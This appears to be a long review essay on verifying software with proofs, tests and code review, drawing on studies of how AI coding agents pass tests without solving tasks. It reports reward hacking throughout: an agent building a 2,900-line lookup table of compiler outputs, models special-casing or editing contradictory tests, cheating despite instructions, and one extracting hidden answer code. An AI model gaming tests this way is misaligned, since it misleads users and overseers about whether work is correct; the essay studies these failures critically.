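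Readers also want to understand why something works, and a proof that a checker accepts may not help them do so. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) ran a separate check of the Lean code, found no errors, and then began a guide for human readers with the help of several models. Two days after the release, the draft was 265 pages long and still relied on thirteen hypotheses that it didn't prove. Anthropic's agents had earlier written 13 million lines of Lean to prove Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days. According to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*, Kevin Buzzard, who has led a project to do the same by hand since 2024, compiled the code and said that we learn nothing about mathematics from the result.

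Understanding a program is useful in practice because programs change. Suppose a calendar reform made the year 4000 an ordinary year. Someone who maintains A can see where the new exception belongs, while someone who maintains the version with 16 must first work out what the 16 is for, even if that version has been proved correct. Langley expects automation to make this kind of difficulty less important for proofs, since a model can redo a proof after each change. If models can also redo the program, the maintainer may never need to know about the 16, but will still have to add the year 4000 rule to the specification and check that it is right.

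## Programs that pass their tests without solving the task

Most software has neither a specification that could support a proof nor tests that cover every case, so a program can pass its tests and still be wrong. This was already a serious problem for automatic bug-repair tools before language models could write useful code.

### Automatic repair before language models

An automatic repair tool starts with a buggy program that fails at least one of its tests. It tries small edits, such as deleting a line or copying one from elsewhere in the program, until every test passes. GenProg, one of the best-known tools, was credited with fixing 55 of 105 bugs in C programs. *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* (Qi, Long and colleagues, 2015) checks the repairs from GenProg and two related tools, and introduces a fourth tool, Kali,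 for comparison.

| Tool | Bugs reportedly fixed | Bugs with a repair that really passes | Bugs with a correct repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenProg | 55 | 18 | 2 |
| RSRepair | 24 | 10 | 2 |
| AE | 54 | 27 | 3 |
| Kali | – | 27 | 3 |

The first drop, from 55 bugs to 18 for GenProg, came from faulty test scripts. Some checked only that the program finished without reporting an error, and ignored its output. The second drop came from tests that ran properly but covered too little. GenProg had repairs that passed properly run tests for 18 bugs, but a correct repair for only 2 of them. RSRepair had a correct repair for 2 of 10 such bugs, and AE for 3 of 27.

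Of GenProg's 110 passing repairs, 104 were equivalent to a single edit that deleted functionality, such as making a function return early. Some of these edits removed safety checks and opened security holes. Kali, which can only delete functionality, did at least as well as the other three systems.

Qi and colleagues then added tests that exposed each wrong repair and ran GenProg again, and it found no repairs. The added tests ruled out the wrong repairs but didn't enable GenProg to find correct ones. A later tool could make a wider range of edits, which included correct repairs for 20 of the 105 bugs. The edits GenProg could make included correct repairs for only 3 of those 20.

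*Automatic Repair of Real Bugs in Java* (2018) reports a manual check of 84 repairs to Java programs. All 84 passed their tests, but 61 were incorrect and 11 were correct.

In *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?* (2015), Smith, Barr and colleagues checked repairs by running held-out tests instead of by reading the repairs. They collected 998 faulty programs from students in a beginners' course. Each assignment had two independent sets of tests, so the first could guide the repair and the second could be used to check it. Repairs often broke behaviour that the first set tested poorly, and they overfitted more when that set covered less of the program. According to *Patch Quality and Diversity of Invariant-Guided Search-Based Program Repair* (2020), a large majority of the study's repairs were incorrect.

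The students overfitted too, and the tools did no worse. The students never saw the course's tests and learned only how many there were and how many their program passed. So a program can overfit even if nobody intends to cheat or sees the tests, as long as someone keeps revising it until it passes.

### Four kinds of false pass

Programs B and C show two ways to pass the leap-year tests without following the rule. Here is a third:

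```python
# Program D
def is_leap(year):
    return year >= 2000 and year % 4 == 0
```

D also passes all four tests. It has no special case for any tested year, but its rule happens to give the right answers for all four because the correct answer for the only tested year before 2000 is no.

The fourth kind can occur only in a program with at least two features. Suppose a calendar program has A's leap-year function and another function that adds days to a date but always counts 28 days in February. Both functions can pass their own tests, but the program will give 1 March as the day after 28 February 2024.

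| Kind | How it shows in the source | How it does on new inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Lookup of test inputs | Tested inputs stored with their answers, and no method | Gives the same default answer to everything else. B is right for 76% of years up to 9999, because most aren't leap years. |
| Special case added to a real method | A branch for a tested input inside otherwise general code | Wrong wherever the method is wrong and no special case hides it. C is right for 99.3% of years. |
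| Heuristic that suits the tests | A general rule, but not the specified one | Wrong in whole regions that the tests missed. D is right for 94.6% of years. |
| Features that work singly but not together | Each part looks reasonable, but the parts make different assumptions | Passes tests of one feature and fails tests that combine them |

A reviewer can often spot a lookup or a special case without knowing the task well, because the test inputs appear in the code. But the reviewer has to know the leap-year rule to reject D, and has to compare two functions that may be thousands of lines apart to find the error in the calendar program.

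A program's score on held-out tests doesn't show which kind it is. B scores fairly well, but a lookup table for a task with many possible outputs would get almost nothing right. C's single special case looks more suspicious than D's rule, but C makes far fewer errors.

Agents that can change the tests, or the software that runs them, can also make a wrong program pass by tampering with those.

### Lookup tables and special cases

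In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) had coding agents build 30 substantial programs, including databases and an operating system kernel, while working against visible tests. The C compiler task produced one of the clearest examples of a lookup table. OpenAI's agent Codex ran the visible test programs through GCC, an existing compiler, and stored the outputs in a table of 2,900 lines. When Codex's "compiler" receives a program, it computes a short fingerprint of the text, looks it up in the table and produces code that prints the stored output. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones.

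Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out tests. The software that managed the run selected the version that scored best on the visible tests, which was the lookup table. This selection alone, without any training, replaced a partly working program with a useless one.

A program can also pass a test by storing a single digit of the answer. *TESTJACK* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a task from Open Library, an online book catalogue. When the site moves readers' notes from one book record to another, some may conflict with notes already there. The function has to leave those notes unchanged, move the others and report how many it couldn't move. The official test contains one conflict and no other notes to move. GPT-5.6's program passes this test, but whenever there is a conflict, it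 abandons the whole move and reports one failure, regardless of how many notes conflict.

This looks like special-casing, but according to the task description, the conflict in its example counts as "one failure". Yao and colleagues therefore make no claim about whether the model meant to exploit the test.

To avoid this uncertainty, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini changed the tests of existing coding tasks in *ImpossibleBench* (2025) so that the tests contradict the specification. In the leap-year example, they might change the expected answer for 1900 to yes but leave the description of the Gregorian rule unchanged. Only a program that breaks the rule could then pass. The researchers instructed the models to stop and point out flawed tests instead of writing code to pass them.

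The researchers made a second version of each task by keeping the original test and adding one that contradicted it. The leap-year function would then have to return both false and true for 1900. No function that always returns the same output for the same input can pass both tests, but some models wrote programs that counted their calls and changed their output.

GPT-5 passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks with one changed answer and 54% of the SWE-bench tasks with contradictory tests. It passed only 2.9% of the tasks with one changed answer from LiveCodeBench, a set of self-contained algorithm problems. These rates cover every kind of cheating, including edits to the tests. On the SWE-bench tasks with one changed answer, OpenAI's models mostly used special-casing, while the Claude models and Qwen3-Coder mostly edited the tests.

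On the simpler LiveCodeBench tasks with contradictory tests, GPT-5's pass rate fell from 92% under looser instructions to 1% under the strictest, though OpenAI's o3 still passed 33% under those. On SWE-bench tasks, stricter instructions only reduced GPT-5's pass rate from 66% to 54%. The loosest instructions asked for a function that both follows the specification and "pass[es] all tests", so a model that special-cased a test was arguably doing part of what the user had asked. The results with strict instructions are therefore better evidence that models ignore what users want.

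Telling a model not to cheat doesn't always help. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reproduces results that METR published in 2025. The rate of cheating was 80% with the original prompt, 80% with "Please do not cheat" added, and 95% when the prompt asked the model to use only methods that the task's designer probably intended.

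Hiding the tests reduced the pass rate on the impossible tasks to almost zero, but the models also did worse on the original tasks. Letting them read but not edit the tests restored their performance, though they could still special-case the tests.

These rates don't measure how often models special-case tests in ordinary work, where a program that solves the task can pass. They do show that many 2025 models would, knowingly or unknowingly, follow a test over a written specification when the two conflicted, and that being able to see the tests made this possible.

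### Fitting code to visible tests

Models use visible tests even when told not to. Ben Sghaier, Delcourt and Sahraoui (2025), in *Artificial or Just Artful?*, gave five fairly small models 148 hard Python tasks. They showed the models none, half or all of the tests, and in some runs told them not to use the tests to write the code.

Microsoft's Phi-4 passed 23.6% of the tasks on its first attempt when it was shown no tests, and 54.7% when it was shown all of them. When the researchers showed it all the tests but forbade it to use them, it passed 56.8%. The ban changed the other four models' pass rates by about three percentage points or less.

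Compared with its programs written without tests, Phi-4 added about 33 lines on average when it was allowed to use the tests, but only 9 when it was forbidden to. It passed the tests just as often with the smaller changes. A reviewer comparing the programs might have thought the model was mostly obeying the ban.

Much of this improvement probably came from solving the task. Some descriptions left out details that the tests required, such as the exact wording of an error message, and a model could learn those only from the tests. But fitting a program to the tests can also narrow what it handles. One task asked for data from "a given URL or local file". Without the tests, the models expected an ordinary file path, but with them they handled only addresses beginning with `file://`, the form used in the tests. Like D, this is a heuristic that suits the tests.

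Copying from tests can even make a program fail them. In another task, the program had to raise an error if some data was missing. One test contained an empty dictionary, a Python structure for storing pairs of values, and a model's program used one as the default for missing data, so it never raised the error. Phi-4 also tended to write flatter, less reusable code when it saw tests. For one task, it used four helper functions when it didn't see the tests and at most one when it did, and both versions passed.

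Ben Sghaier and colleagues scored the programs on the tests they had shown the models, so their figures don't measure overfitting. Ahmed and colleagues measured it with held-out tests on 449 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. For each bug, the same model wrote both a repair and a test. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 229 repairs passed the model's own test, but 50 of these (21.8%) failed the benchmark's tests. With GPT-4o, 176 repairs passed the model's own test, and 58 of these (33.0%) failed the benchmark's tests.

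The researchers then tried to improve the 220 Claude repairs that had failed the model's own test. They showed the model what had gone wrong and let it revise the repair or the test up to 15 times. After these revisions, 22 more repairs passed the model's test, but 14 of them failed the benchmark's tests. Of the other 8, one had already been correct, and the revisions broke two other correct repairs, so the net gain was five correct repairs.

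Hiding the test from the model helped little. When the model learned only whether it had passed, 14 more repairs passed the model's own test, but 8 of them failed the benchmark's. The students in the 2015 study also overfitted, although they had learned only how many tests they passed.

A test written by a model can also be wrong, and a repair may then fail the benchmark because it does exactly what the test required. Ahmed and colleagues didn't separate weak tests from weak repairs, so their 21.8% is the rate at which passing the model's own test was misleading, not a rate of gaming.

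A repair can pass the right tests for a bug and still break other behaviour. When Claude could use the benchmark's own tests for the new behaviour, 13 of the 223 repairs that passed them (5.8%) failed older tests of behaviour that should have stayed the same.

Low coverage of the changed lines was a warning sign of overfitting that was visible without held-out tests. The model's own test typically ran every changed line in repairs that passed both sets of tests, but a median of less than 80% of them in repairs that overfitted. The lines the test never ran would be a good place for a reviewer to start.

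### Features that fail in combination

The parts of a larger program can conflict in many more ways. Each visible test in SpecBench checks a single feature, while the held-out tests combine features that the specification already requires to work together. For a database, separate visible tests check that it can join two tables, group rows and filter the groups. A held-out test might combine all three in one query.

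In one database, each feature had separate code. The grouping code couldn't find columns that came from a join, so queries that combined grouping with a join failed. The database passed all the visible tests but only 35% of the held-out tests.

Zhao and colleagues call the difference between the two scores the reward hacking gap:

gap = share of visible tests passed − share of held-out tests passed.

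Agents nearly always scored close to the maximum on the visible tests, but the gap varied widely. The 90th-percentile gap, which only a tenth of runs exceeded, rose by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in code. The largest gap was 21 points on tasks that needed fewer than 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks that needed more than 25,000. Size explained only about a fifth of the variation, so some small programs did badly and some large ones did well.

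Zhao and colleagues argue that any gap reflects gaming, because the held-out tests don't add requirements and a program that met the specification would pass both sets. But a program can fail to meet its specification because of honest bugs. Suppose a database handles each feature correctly 95% of the time, and the errors are independent. It passes 95% of the single-feature tests, but a test that combines k features passes with probability

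0.95^k.

For three features this is 86%, and for five it is 77%. The gap would be 9 or 18 points even though nobody had tried to game the tests. It would grow as the agent fixed the errors that the visible tests revealed, because the visible score would approach 100% while other errors remained.

The benchmark's own results also count against the claim. Zhao and colleagues examined programs by hand and found that deliberate exploits were rare. They say the database with separate features wasn't one. They also added visible tests that combined features. On one database task, this cut the gap from 35 points to 9, which suggests the agent could build what was needed once the visible tests checked for it. But the gap grew by 25 points on the C compiler and barely changed on several other tasks. The researchers think these combinations were simply hard to get right.

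A program can score lower on held-out tests than on visible ones even if it wasn't written to game the visible ones. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the 186,000 lines of Claude's C Compiler under human supervision, working against a different set of tests from SpecBench's. The compiler passed 97.8% of SpecBench's visible tests and 83.3% of the held-out ones, a gap of 14.5 points. Gaming can't explain the gap, because the visible tests played no part in the compiler's development. Nearly all of the gap came from invalid programs that a C compiler should reject, such as one that declares the same variable twice. The tests used in development contained only valid programs, so they didn't reveal that the compiler lacked these checks.

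I would therefore treat the gap as a measure of how misleading the visible tests are. It doesn't show why they mislead, which matters because hiding some tests can deter an agent from writing a lookup table but won't help one that can't yet make joins and groups work together. A small gap doesn't prove quality either, since a program that fails both sets of tests has no gap.

### Wrong programs among benchmark successes

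The benchmarks that researchers use to compare models also accept many wrong programs. Yao and colleagues examined 4,487 programs and repairs that had passed the official tests of five benchmarks. The models that wrote them included Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. For each one, a GPT-5.5 agent did the following:

1. It listed what the task description required and noted which requirements the official tests covered.
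2. It read the program for missing behaviour, special cases and branches that the tests never ran.
3. It wrote a new test for each suspected error. The test had to fail on the program and pass on the benchmark's reference solution.
4. A second agent compared the test with the task description and rejected it if it required something that the description didn't.

A program counted as refuted if it failed at least one of the tests that survived.

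| Benchmark | Passed official tests | Refuted | Share refuted |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE | 2,848 | 1,240 | 43.5% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 805 | 61 | 7.6% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 751 | 219 | 29.2% |
| SkillsBench | 55 | 10 | 18.2% |
| SWE-Marathon | 28 | 15 | 53.6% |
| All | 4,487 | 1,545 | 34.4% |

Counting the refuted programs as failures lowers the models' overall success rate from 50.6% to 33.2%. DeepSWE supplied most of the programs, so it largely determines the overall rate. Its designers wrote its tests by hand to avoid weak ones, so the high rate of refuted programs there suggests that writing tests carefully isn't enough for large tasks.

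Many of the refuted programs were unfinished. One task was to make Navidrome, a music server, keep a record of the artwork for each album. GPT-5.6's program collected the names of the image files but never created the database column to store them. The official test checked only whether the program collected the names. Other tests in the project would have failed at once, but the benchmark doesn't run them.

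Some programs came closer to gaming the tests. In a DeepSWE task, a program had to produce compressed data, and a test checked that one piece of data was smaller than another. When the first piece was too large, one model's program cut bytes off the end until it was small enough, which made the data impossible to decompress. A comment in the code said "Just force it to be strictly smaller if possible". The program passed the test because the length was right, though anyone who read that comment would have rejected it.

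Yao and colleagues don't give a separate rate for gaming, and the 34.4% includes every kind of error. It also depends on a model's judgement of what each task required. They found at least one ambiguous requirement in 29 of the 113 DeepSWE tasks. In one of those tasks, all 30 programs they examined failed a new test because they followed one of two possible readings of the description and the reference solution followed the other. Their method is meant to avoid counting such cases against the program, but it relies partly on how many models made the same choice. On the other hand, a program in which the agent found no errors may still have some.

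Their results also suggest that reading a program helps in writing good tests for it. On three of the benchmarks, they tried a method that audited fewer programs. An agent first wrote extra tests from the task description, official tests and reference solution, without seeing any model's program. These tests caught only 13.4% of the programs that the full audit had refuted. The agent then audited a few sampled programs per task and ran the resulting tests on all the others, which raised the figure to 72.4%. This method was less reliable than the full audit, which agreed with only about half of its refutations.

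### Whether stronger models do it more

The evidence on which models are more inclined to cheat is mixed, partly because the studies count different things. In SpecBench, weaker models scored about as well as stronger ones on the visible tests but much worse on the held-out tests. If most of this gap comes from unintentional bugs, we would expect it to be larger for weaker models, and it is little evidence that they cheat more.

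*ImpossibleBench* found the opposite pattern, with more capable models generally passing more of the impossible tasks. But passing them takes skill as well as willingness, since a model has to work out what a test checks before it can write a special case for it. More capable models also don't necessarily cheat more. Within the Claude family, the newer Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 cheated less than Sonnet 3.7.

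According to Rogero's summary of newer results, the company Cursor reported in June 2026 that more capable models generally cheated more, except among the GPT models. Cursor used a model to audit 731 trajectories of Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro, and the auditor judged that 63% of the successful repairs came from finding a known solution. Such copying differs from the four kinds of false pass because the copied program may be correct, and, as in Xiaomi's pytest case, it can be detected only from the trajectory.

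METR also found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model it had evaluated on the same set of software tasks. Held-out tests offer little protection if a model can find them, and in one task GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

Task difficulty may explain some of the disagreement. Rogero cites a benchmark by Kunvar Thaman in which models that didn't cheat on standard tasks sometimes cheated on harder versions. A stronger model is less likely to need a shortcut on any given task, but people also give it harder tasks, and it can carry out shortcuts that a weaker model couldn't. To separate these effects, a comparison would have to give each model tasks that are about equally hard for it.

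## How many errors tests and reviewers each catch

Researchers can count the errors that a check misses only if they have another way to tell which programs are wrong. They have used lists of known faults, stronger tests and more careful reading. Stronger tests and careful readers are sometimes wrong too, so many of the rates below are less exact than they look.

### Programmers who read and programmers who tested

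The best-known controlled comparison is decades older than code written by language models. Basili and Selby (1985), in *Comparing the Effectiveness of Software Testing Strategies*, asked 32 professional programmers and 42 students to look for faults in short programs, the longest of which had 365 lines. The study also appeared as a journal article in 1987. There were four programs, with 34 faults that the researchers already knew about. Each person used three methods, each on a different program:

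- **Code reading:** they read the specification and the source, worked out what each small part did, combined the parts into a description of the whole program, and compared it with the specification. They couldn't run anything.
- **Functional testing:** they wrote tests from the specification and ran them, without seeing the source.
- **Structural testing:** they wrote tests that ran every statement in the source, and only then received the specification to compare the results with.

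The professionals found an average of 5.09 faults per program by reading, 4.47 by functional testing and 3.25 by structural testing. The programs they examined contained 9, 7 and 12 faults. Reading was also faster, at 3.3 faults an hour compared with 1.8 for either kind of testing. The professionals had believed functional testing was the most effective method. The students did about equally well with reading and functional testing.

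The tests that people wrote made only 68% of the faults visible in a program's output, and people then noticed only about 70% of the visible ones. One program printed the error message "word to long", and roughly three quarters of the testers whose runs displayed it didn't report the misspelling. Today's unit tests compare results automatically, so they catch most of the visible faults that people would overlook if the expected answers are right, but they still miss faults that the tests don't make visible.

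The methods also found different kinds of faults. Readers found nearly half of the faults in how parts of a program work together, while each kind of testing found less than a third. Functional testing found about two thirds of the faults that made a program take the wrong path, and reading found less than half. The professionals also estimated what share of the faults they had found. The readers' estimates correlated fairly closely with their actual results (0.79), but the functional testers' estimates had no detectable relation to theirs.

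Later experiments didn't confirm that reading finds more faults. Miller's *Applying Meta-Analytical Procedures to Software Engineering Experiments* collects results from five teams. They include two earlier experiments, by Hetzel and by Myers, and two sets of replications, one by Kamsties and Lott and the other by Roper, Wood and Miller (1997) in *An Empirical Evaluation of Defect Detection Techniques*. The table gives the average share of faults people found.

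| Experiment | Code reading | Functional testing | Structural testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hetzel | 37.3% | 47.7% | 46.7% |
| Myers | 38.0% | 30.0% | 36.0% |
| Basili and Selby | 54.1% | 54.6% | 41.2% |
| Kamsties and Lott | 43.9% | 44.2% | 35.0% |
| Roper and colleagues | 43.4% | 55.1% | 57.9% |

Hetzel's last figure is for a mixture of methods. The row for Basili and Selby combines professionals and students, and the advantage of reading disappears in the combined figures. Miller tried to merge the results statistically and concluded that they varied too much to support a single answer. Roper and colleagues found that their 47 students did about equally well with all three methods, and that the relative success of each method depended on the program and its faults. The methods were consistently much more effective in combination.

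These people were looking for honest mistakes in small programs, and no one had written the programs to pass particular tests. The figures are therefore a poor guide to how often either check would catch a program like B. But they show that skilled people using one method on a short program can miss about half of its faults.

### Catching programs that cheat

In *EvilGenie* (2025, revised May 2026), Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld compared tests and code review on programs written by models. They gave coding agents 154 hard problems from LiveCodeBench and a file of visible tests that the agents could read and edit. For each problem, they held back a random 30% of the tests, up to ten. A model reviewer then received the problem and the final source, and classified the program as a cheat, a heuristic or an honest attempt.

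The reviewer's job was narrower than finding errors. Of the programs that Anthropic's agent Claude Code wrote for the 145 problems with sound tests, 35% were honest but wrong, and the reviewer was supposed to classify those as honest.

Three of Claude Code's programs passed every visible and held-out test without solving the problem in general. One heuristic the researchers describe solves small inputs by brute force and returns a fixed answer, such as 0, for all large ones. It passes if that answer happens to be right for the large inputs in the tests. The held-out tests came from the same pool as the visible ones, unlike in SpecBench, so an unusual input missing from one set was likely to be missing from the other.

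A failed held-out test was also weak evidence of cheating. Across all 154 problems and three agents, 14 programs passed the visible tests and failed at least one held-out test. Seven were cheats, three were heuristics, and four were honest attempts. Three of the honest attempts were too slow and one missed an unusual case, and each failed only one held-out test. The tests were right to reject these four programs, but treating every such failure as cheating would have mislabeled them.

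The model reviewer, GPT-5, did very well by comparison. On the problems with sound tests, it missed none of the known cheats and wrongly flagged one program for containing an adjustable parameter. On the other nine problems, it missed two cheats. In both cases the agent had matched an incorrect test, and the reviewer hadn't seen the tests.

But there were only 12 known cases, and the way the researchers found them favours the reviewer. People examined 27 programs, most of them because an automatic check had flagged them, and only spot-checked the rest. A cheat that passed every check would usually count as an honest program, so the study measures how often the reviewer raises a false alarm but not how often it misses a cheat. Gabor and colleagues think it unlikely that many cheats went undetected. They also expect large programs to be harder to review, and note that model reviewers in the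 *ImpossibleBench* study did much worse on SWE-bench than on LiveCodeBench.

### What maintainers reject

The maintainers in METR's study looked for anything that would stop them from merging a change, without knowing whether a model or a person had written it. They gave a main reason for each rejection, which helps to separate problems that better tests could have caught from those that no test of behaviour could catch.

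A better test of the reported problem would have caught changes that didn't fix it or whose fix had a bug, and a wider set of older tests would have caught changes that broke other code. The other common fault was poor code quality, such as needless length or ignoring the project's conventions, which more tests of behaviour wouldn't have revealed.

The share of errors that tests and reviewers each caught depended on the model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the maintainers also found more changes that passed the tests and still didn't work. With Claude Opus 4, many attempts that would previously have failed the tests passed them and fell short only on quality. GPT-5 wrote substantially lower-quality code than the Claude models. Better tests could therefore have replaced more of the reviewing for the weaker models than for the stronger ones.

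METR compared the share of tasks on which each model's change passed the tests with the share on which the maintainers would also have merged it. The second share was 35 percentage points lower on average. The maintainers accepted 68% of already merged human changes, and dividing the second share by that rate reduced the average gap to 24 points.

The adjustment is correct if maintainers reject good changes by models as often as good changes by people and never accept a bad one. The maintainers may have recognised some of the human changes, which would make the 68% acceptance rate for those changes too high and the adjusted gap too large. They worked without the projects' usual automatic checks, and unlike a human contributor, the models could not respond to comments.

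The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is now more than a year old, and METR expected better prompting to remove many of the quality problems. The 24-point difference between test scores and maintainers' decisions therefore applies to models from 2024 and 2025, but it still shows that the two can differ this much on the same changes.

### Errors left after the tests

Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, had three Claude 5.5 models review 90 changes to Django that coding agents had written. All 90 had passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified. The researchers sorted them into 55 wrong changes and 35 correct ones by running stronger tests and then checking every label. Each reviewer could read the whole project and run tests of its own, but had no internet access and couldn't see the official fix.

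Each model reviewed every change at three levels of effort, a setting that controls how much work it does before answering.

| Reviewer | Wrong changes accepted, low effort | Wrong changes accepted, high effort |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | 67% | 45% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 65% | 49% |
| Haiku 5.5 | 78% | 51% |

More effort helped, although the evidence for Sonnet is weaker. A review by Opus cost only about 9 cents on average. Every setting still let through at least 45% of the wrong changes. These changes had already passed one set of tests, so the figures measure what a reviewer adds after testing, and many teams use reviewers this way.

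Over all nine settings, the reviewers accepted wrong changes in 290 of 495 reviews (59%) but rejected correct ones in only 27 of 315 (9%). Even a low rate of false alarms can produce many of them, because most changes that pass the tests are correct. The stronger tests reject about 17% of passing Django changes. Out of 1,000 such changes, a reviewer with these average rates would reject 69 wrong ones and 71 correct ones, so about half of the rejections would be mistakes. The share of wrong changes among those accepted would fall from 17% to 11%.

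When reviewers rejected a wrong change, they usually identified the defect that the stronger test had exposed. Most of their false alarms were objections to behaviour that the official repair also has.

The study's weak point is how it labels changes as wrong. The stronger tests derive from the official repair, and for 32 of the 55 changes labeled wrong, the problem description may not require what the failing test checks. A reviewer that accepted one of those 32 may have been right, so the true miss rate could be quite different from 59%. Finding it would require people to agree on what each description required. Without the 32, the study also no longer establishes that reviewers accept fewer wrong changes at high effort than at low effort.

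Another difficulty was that Opus had memorized some of the official repairs during training. It was more likely to accept a wrong change when it had memorized the repair.

### Correct programs that fail

Rechecking in the Django study reclassified eight changes from wrong to correct, seven of them because a test had required a detail such as a particular helper name or message text. Such tests are common in the benchmarks companies use to compare their models. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a review of 138 problems that the company's model o3 hadn't solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers examined each problem, and they found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of the problems.

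In 35.5% of cases, the tests required details of the solution that the description never mentioned. One task asks for an improvement to the code-checking tool Pylint, and its tests import a new function called `get_annotation`. A correct solution that names the function differently fails before any test checks its behaviour. In another 18.8%, the tests checked features beyond those described. A task from the mathematics library SymPy describes one bug, but its tests cover three because the original developer fixed three at once.

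The 59.4% applies only to the problems OpenAI selected, which were ones a model often failed. If every other problem in the benchmark were sound, the flawed ones would still make up 82 of 500, or 16%. METR found far fewer false failures when its maintainers read 31 changes that had failed the tests. These changes covered 27 problems, and the tests had rejected a valid change on only one of them.

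Both findings can be true. A weak model usually fails because its code is wrong. As models improve, they solve the problems whose tests are correct, so faulty tests cause a growing share of the remaining failures. A rate of faulty tests that hardly mattered for the models of 2024 can therefore distort comparisons between the best models today.

OpenAI had recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, but withdrew that advice after its second audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automatic filter flagged 286 of the benchmark's 731 tasks. Agents investigated the flagged tasks, and a researcher then judged 200 of them broken. Five engineers also reviewed each flagged task and marked 249 as broken. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark is broken. Some tests are too strict, and others are so weak that incomplete solutions pass.

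The best models pass 80.3% of these tasks, which is more than the share that is sound, so they must pass some of the broken ones. Weak tests explain some of these passes, and memorization may explain others. In its earlier audit, OpenAI looked at 31 tasks that GPT-5.2 had solved even though they were almost impossible to solve from their descriptions. One required a parameter named `edit_only`. An equally good programmer who didn't know about this parameter would have failed the test, but GPT-5.2's written reasoning included information about it from a later version of Django.

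Readers found these errors in the tests but didn't fully agree either. The engineers and the agents overlapped on the type of flaw in 74% of cases. The engineers chose weak tests as the main problem for 9.4% of the benchmark, and the agents did so for 4.1%.

### What sways a reviewer

A maintainer who rejects a third of the changes a project has already accepted is partly applying personal taste. Knowing who wrote a change can also affect the decision. *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, a 2026 survey of code reviewers, asked how willing they would be to accept, without asking for more explanation, changes that had passed all automatic checks. For every type of change, more reviewers rated the AI-generated version lower than rated it higher. The difference was smallest for added tests (81 against 39) and largest for rewrites that should leave behaviour unchanged (146 against 21). The survey found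 no evidence that experience made a difference.

This could be a sensible precaution, since the person who submits generated code may not understand it. Other rejections are harder to defend. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (2026) examines changes that maintainers closed as low-quality AI work. Maintainers closed the majority without comment or review, and a few only because the change looked AI-generated. Some of those changes were probably bad, but their closure isn't evidence that they were. METR avoided this problem by hiding the source of each change.

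Model reviewers have biases of their own. Shen and colleagues summarise earlier research in which models grading answers favoured longer answers and their own answers, and were influenced by the order in which they saw them. In research on code, the same reviewer gave different verdicts on repeated runs, and the wording of its instructions could also change its verdicts. On changes written specifically to deceive, one reviewer's average accuracy was only 55.4%.

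Reviewers that don't run the code can also respond to style instead of function, according to Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues (2026) in *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents*. They add that a coding agent's written reasoning can influence a reviewer too much, so they showed their reviewers only the problem and the finished change. This also hides any evidence of copying in the agent's trajectory, and comments in the code can still contain the same persuasive claims.

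Tests can't be swayed in this way, but a test that comes with a change may give no evidence that the change works. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examines changes that coding agents made to speed up software. Of 30 that maintainers had merged, 9 brought no significant gain or made the software slower. In 17 of 28 cases, the tests that came with the change also passed on the old code, so they couldn't have shown that the change did anything. Both checks missed the same errors because neither the tests nor the reviewers measured speed.

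### Choosing among sixteen repairs

A check that is unreliable as a final verdict can still be good at picking the best of several attempts. Raghavendra and colleagues tried this with two fairly small models, which each wrote 16 repairs for every problem in SWE-bench Verified. Their own method works without running the repairs:

1. An agent explores the project and writes a checklist for the problem. The items cover which files should change, whether the repair meets the description, whether it avoids tricks such as weakening tests, and how the code should behave when it runs.
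2. Each item gets a weight from 1 (nice to have) to 3 (essential).
3. A model reviewer reads a repair and marks each item as met or not met.
4. The repair's score is the total weight of the items it meets, divided by the total weight of all items. The repair with the highest score wins.

The researchers compared this with tests an agent wrote for each problem, and with a reviewer that saw only the problem and the repair. A choice counted as correct if it passed the benchmark's hidden tests.

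| How the repair was chosen | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-Coder-30B |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 22.6% | 39.6% |
| By tests that an agent wrote | 33.6% | 49.0% |
| By a reviewer without the project | 37.1% | 50.2% |
| By the checklist | 40.6% | 54.2% |
| Perfect choice | 51.4% | 65.6% |

Choosing among candidate repairs with the checklist achieved 56% to 63% of the possible improvement over choosing at random, while using the generated tests achieved less than 40%. One reason is that a test has to run properly in the project and distinguish between the candidates. If ten repairs pass, the test can't help choose among them, whereas a checklist with a dozen or more weighted items usually can.

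This is good evidence that reading code can beat tests written by a model. It doesn't show that reading beats good tests, because the benchmark's tests decided which choices were correct. A reviewer that noticed a real error those tests had missed would not score higher for it, and might score lower.

The researchers therefore looked separately at repairs that passed the hidden tests but scored below 0.7 on the checklist. GPT-5 classified 54% of the checklist items these repairs failed as useful objections, such as a missed root cause or an unhandled case. It did not count the other 46% as useful, often because they required one particular solution or repeated another item. These percentages are themselves a model reviewer's opinion.

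*R2E-Gym* (2025) combines an agent that writes and runs tests with a trained model that scores repairs without running them. The two had complementary strengths, which agrees with Roper and colleagues' finding with students that reading code and running it tend to miss different errors. Using both to choose among attempts improved results significantly more than using either alone. The combined system solved 51% of SWE-bench Verified, a record at the time for models with public weights.

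### Requiring both checks

The simplest way to combine tests and review is to accept a program only if it passes both. A wrong program then gets through only if both checks miss it, and a correct program is turned away if either check rejects it.

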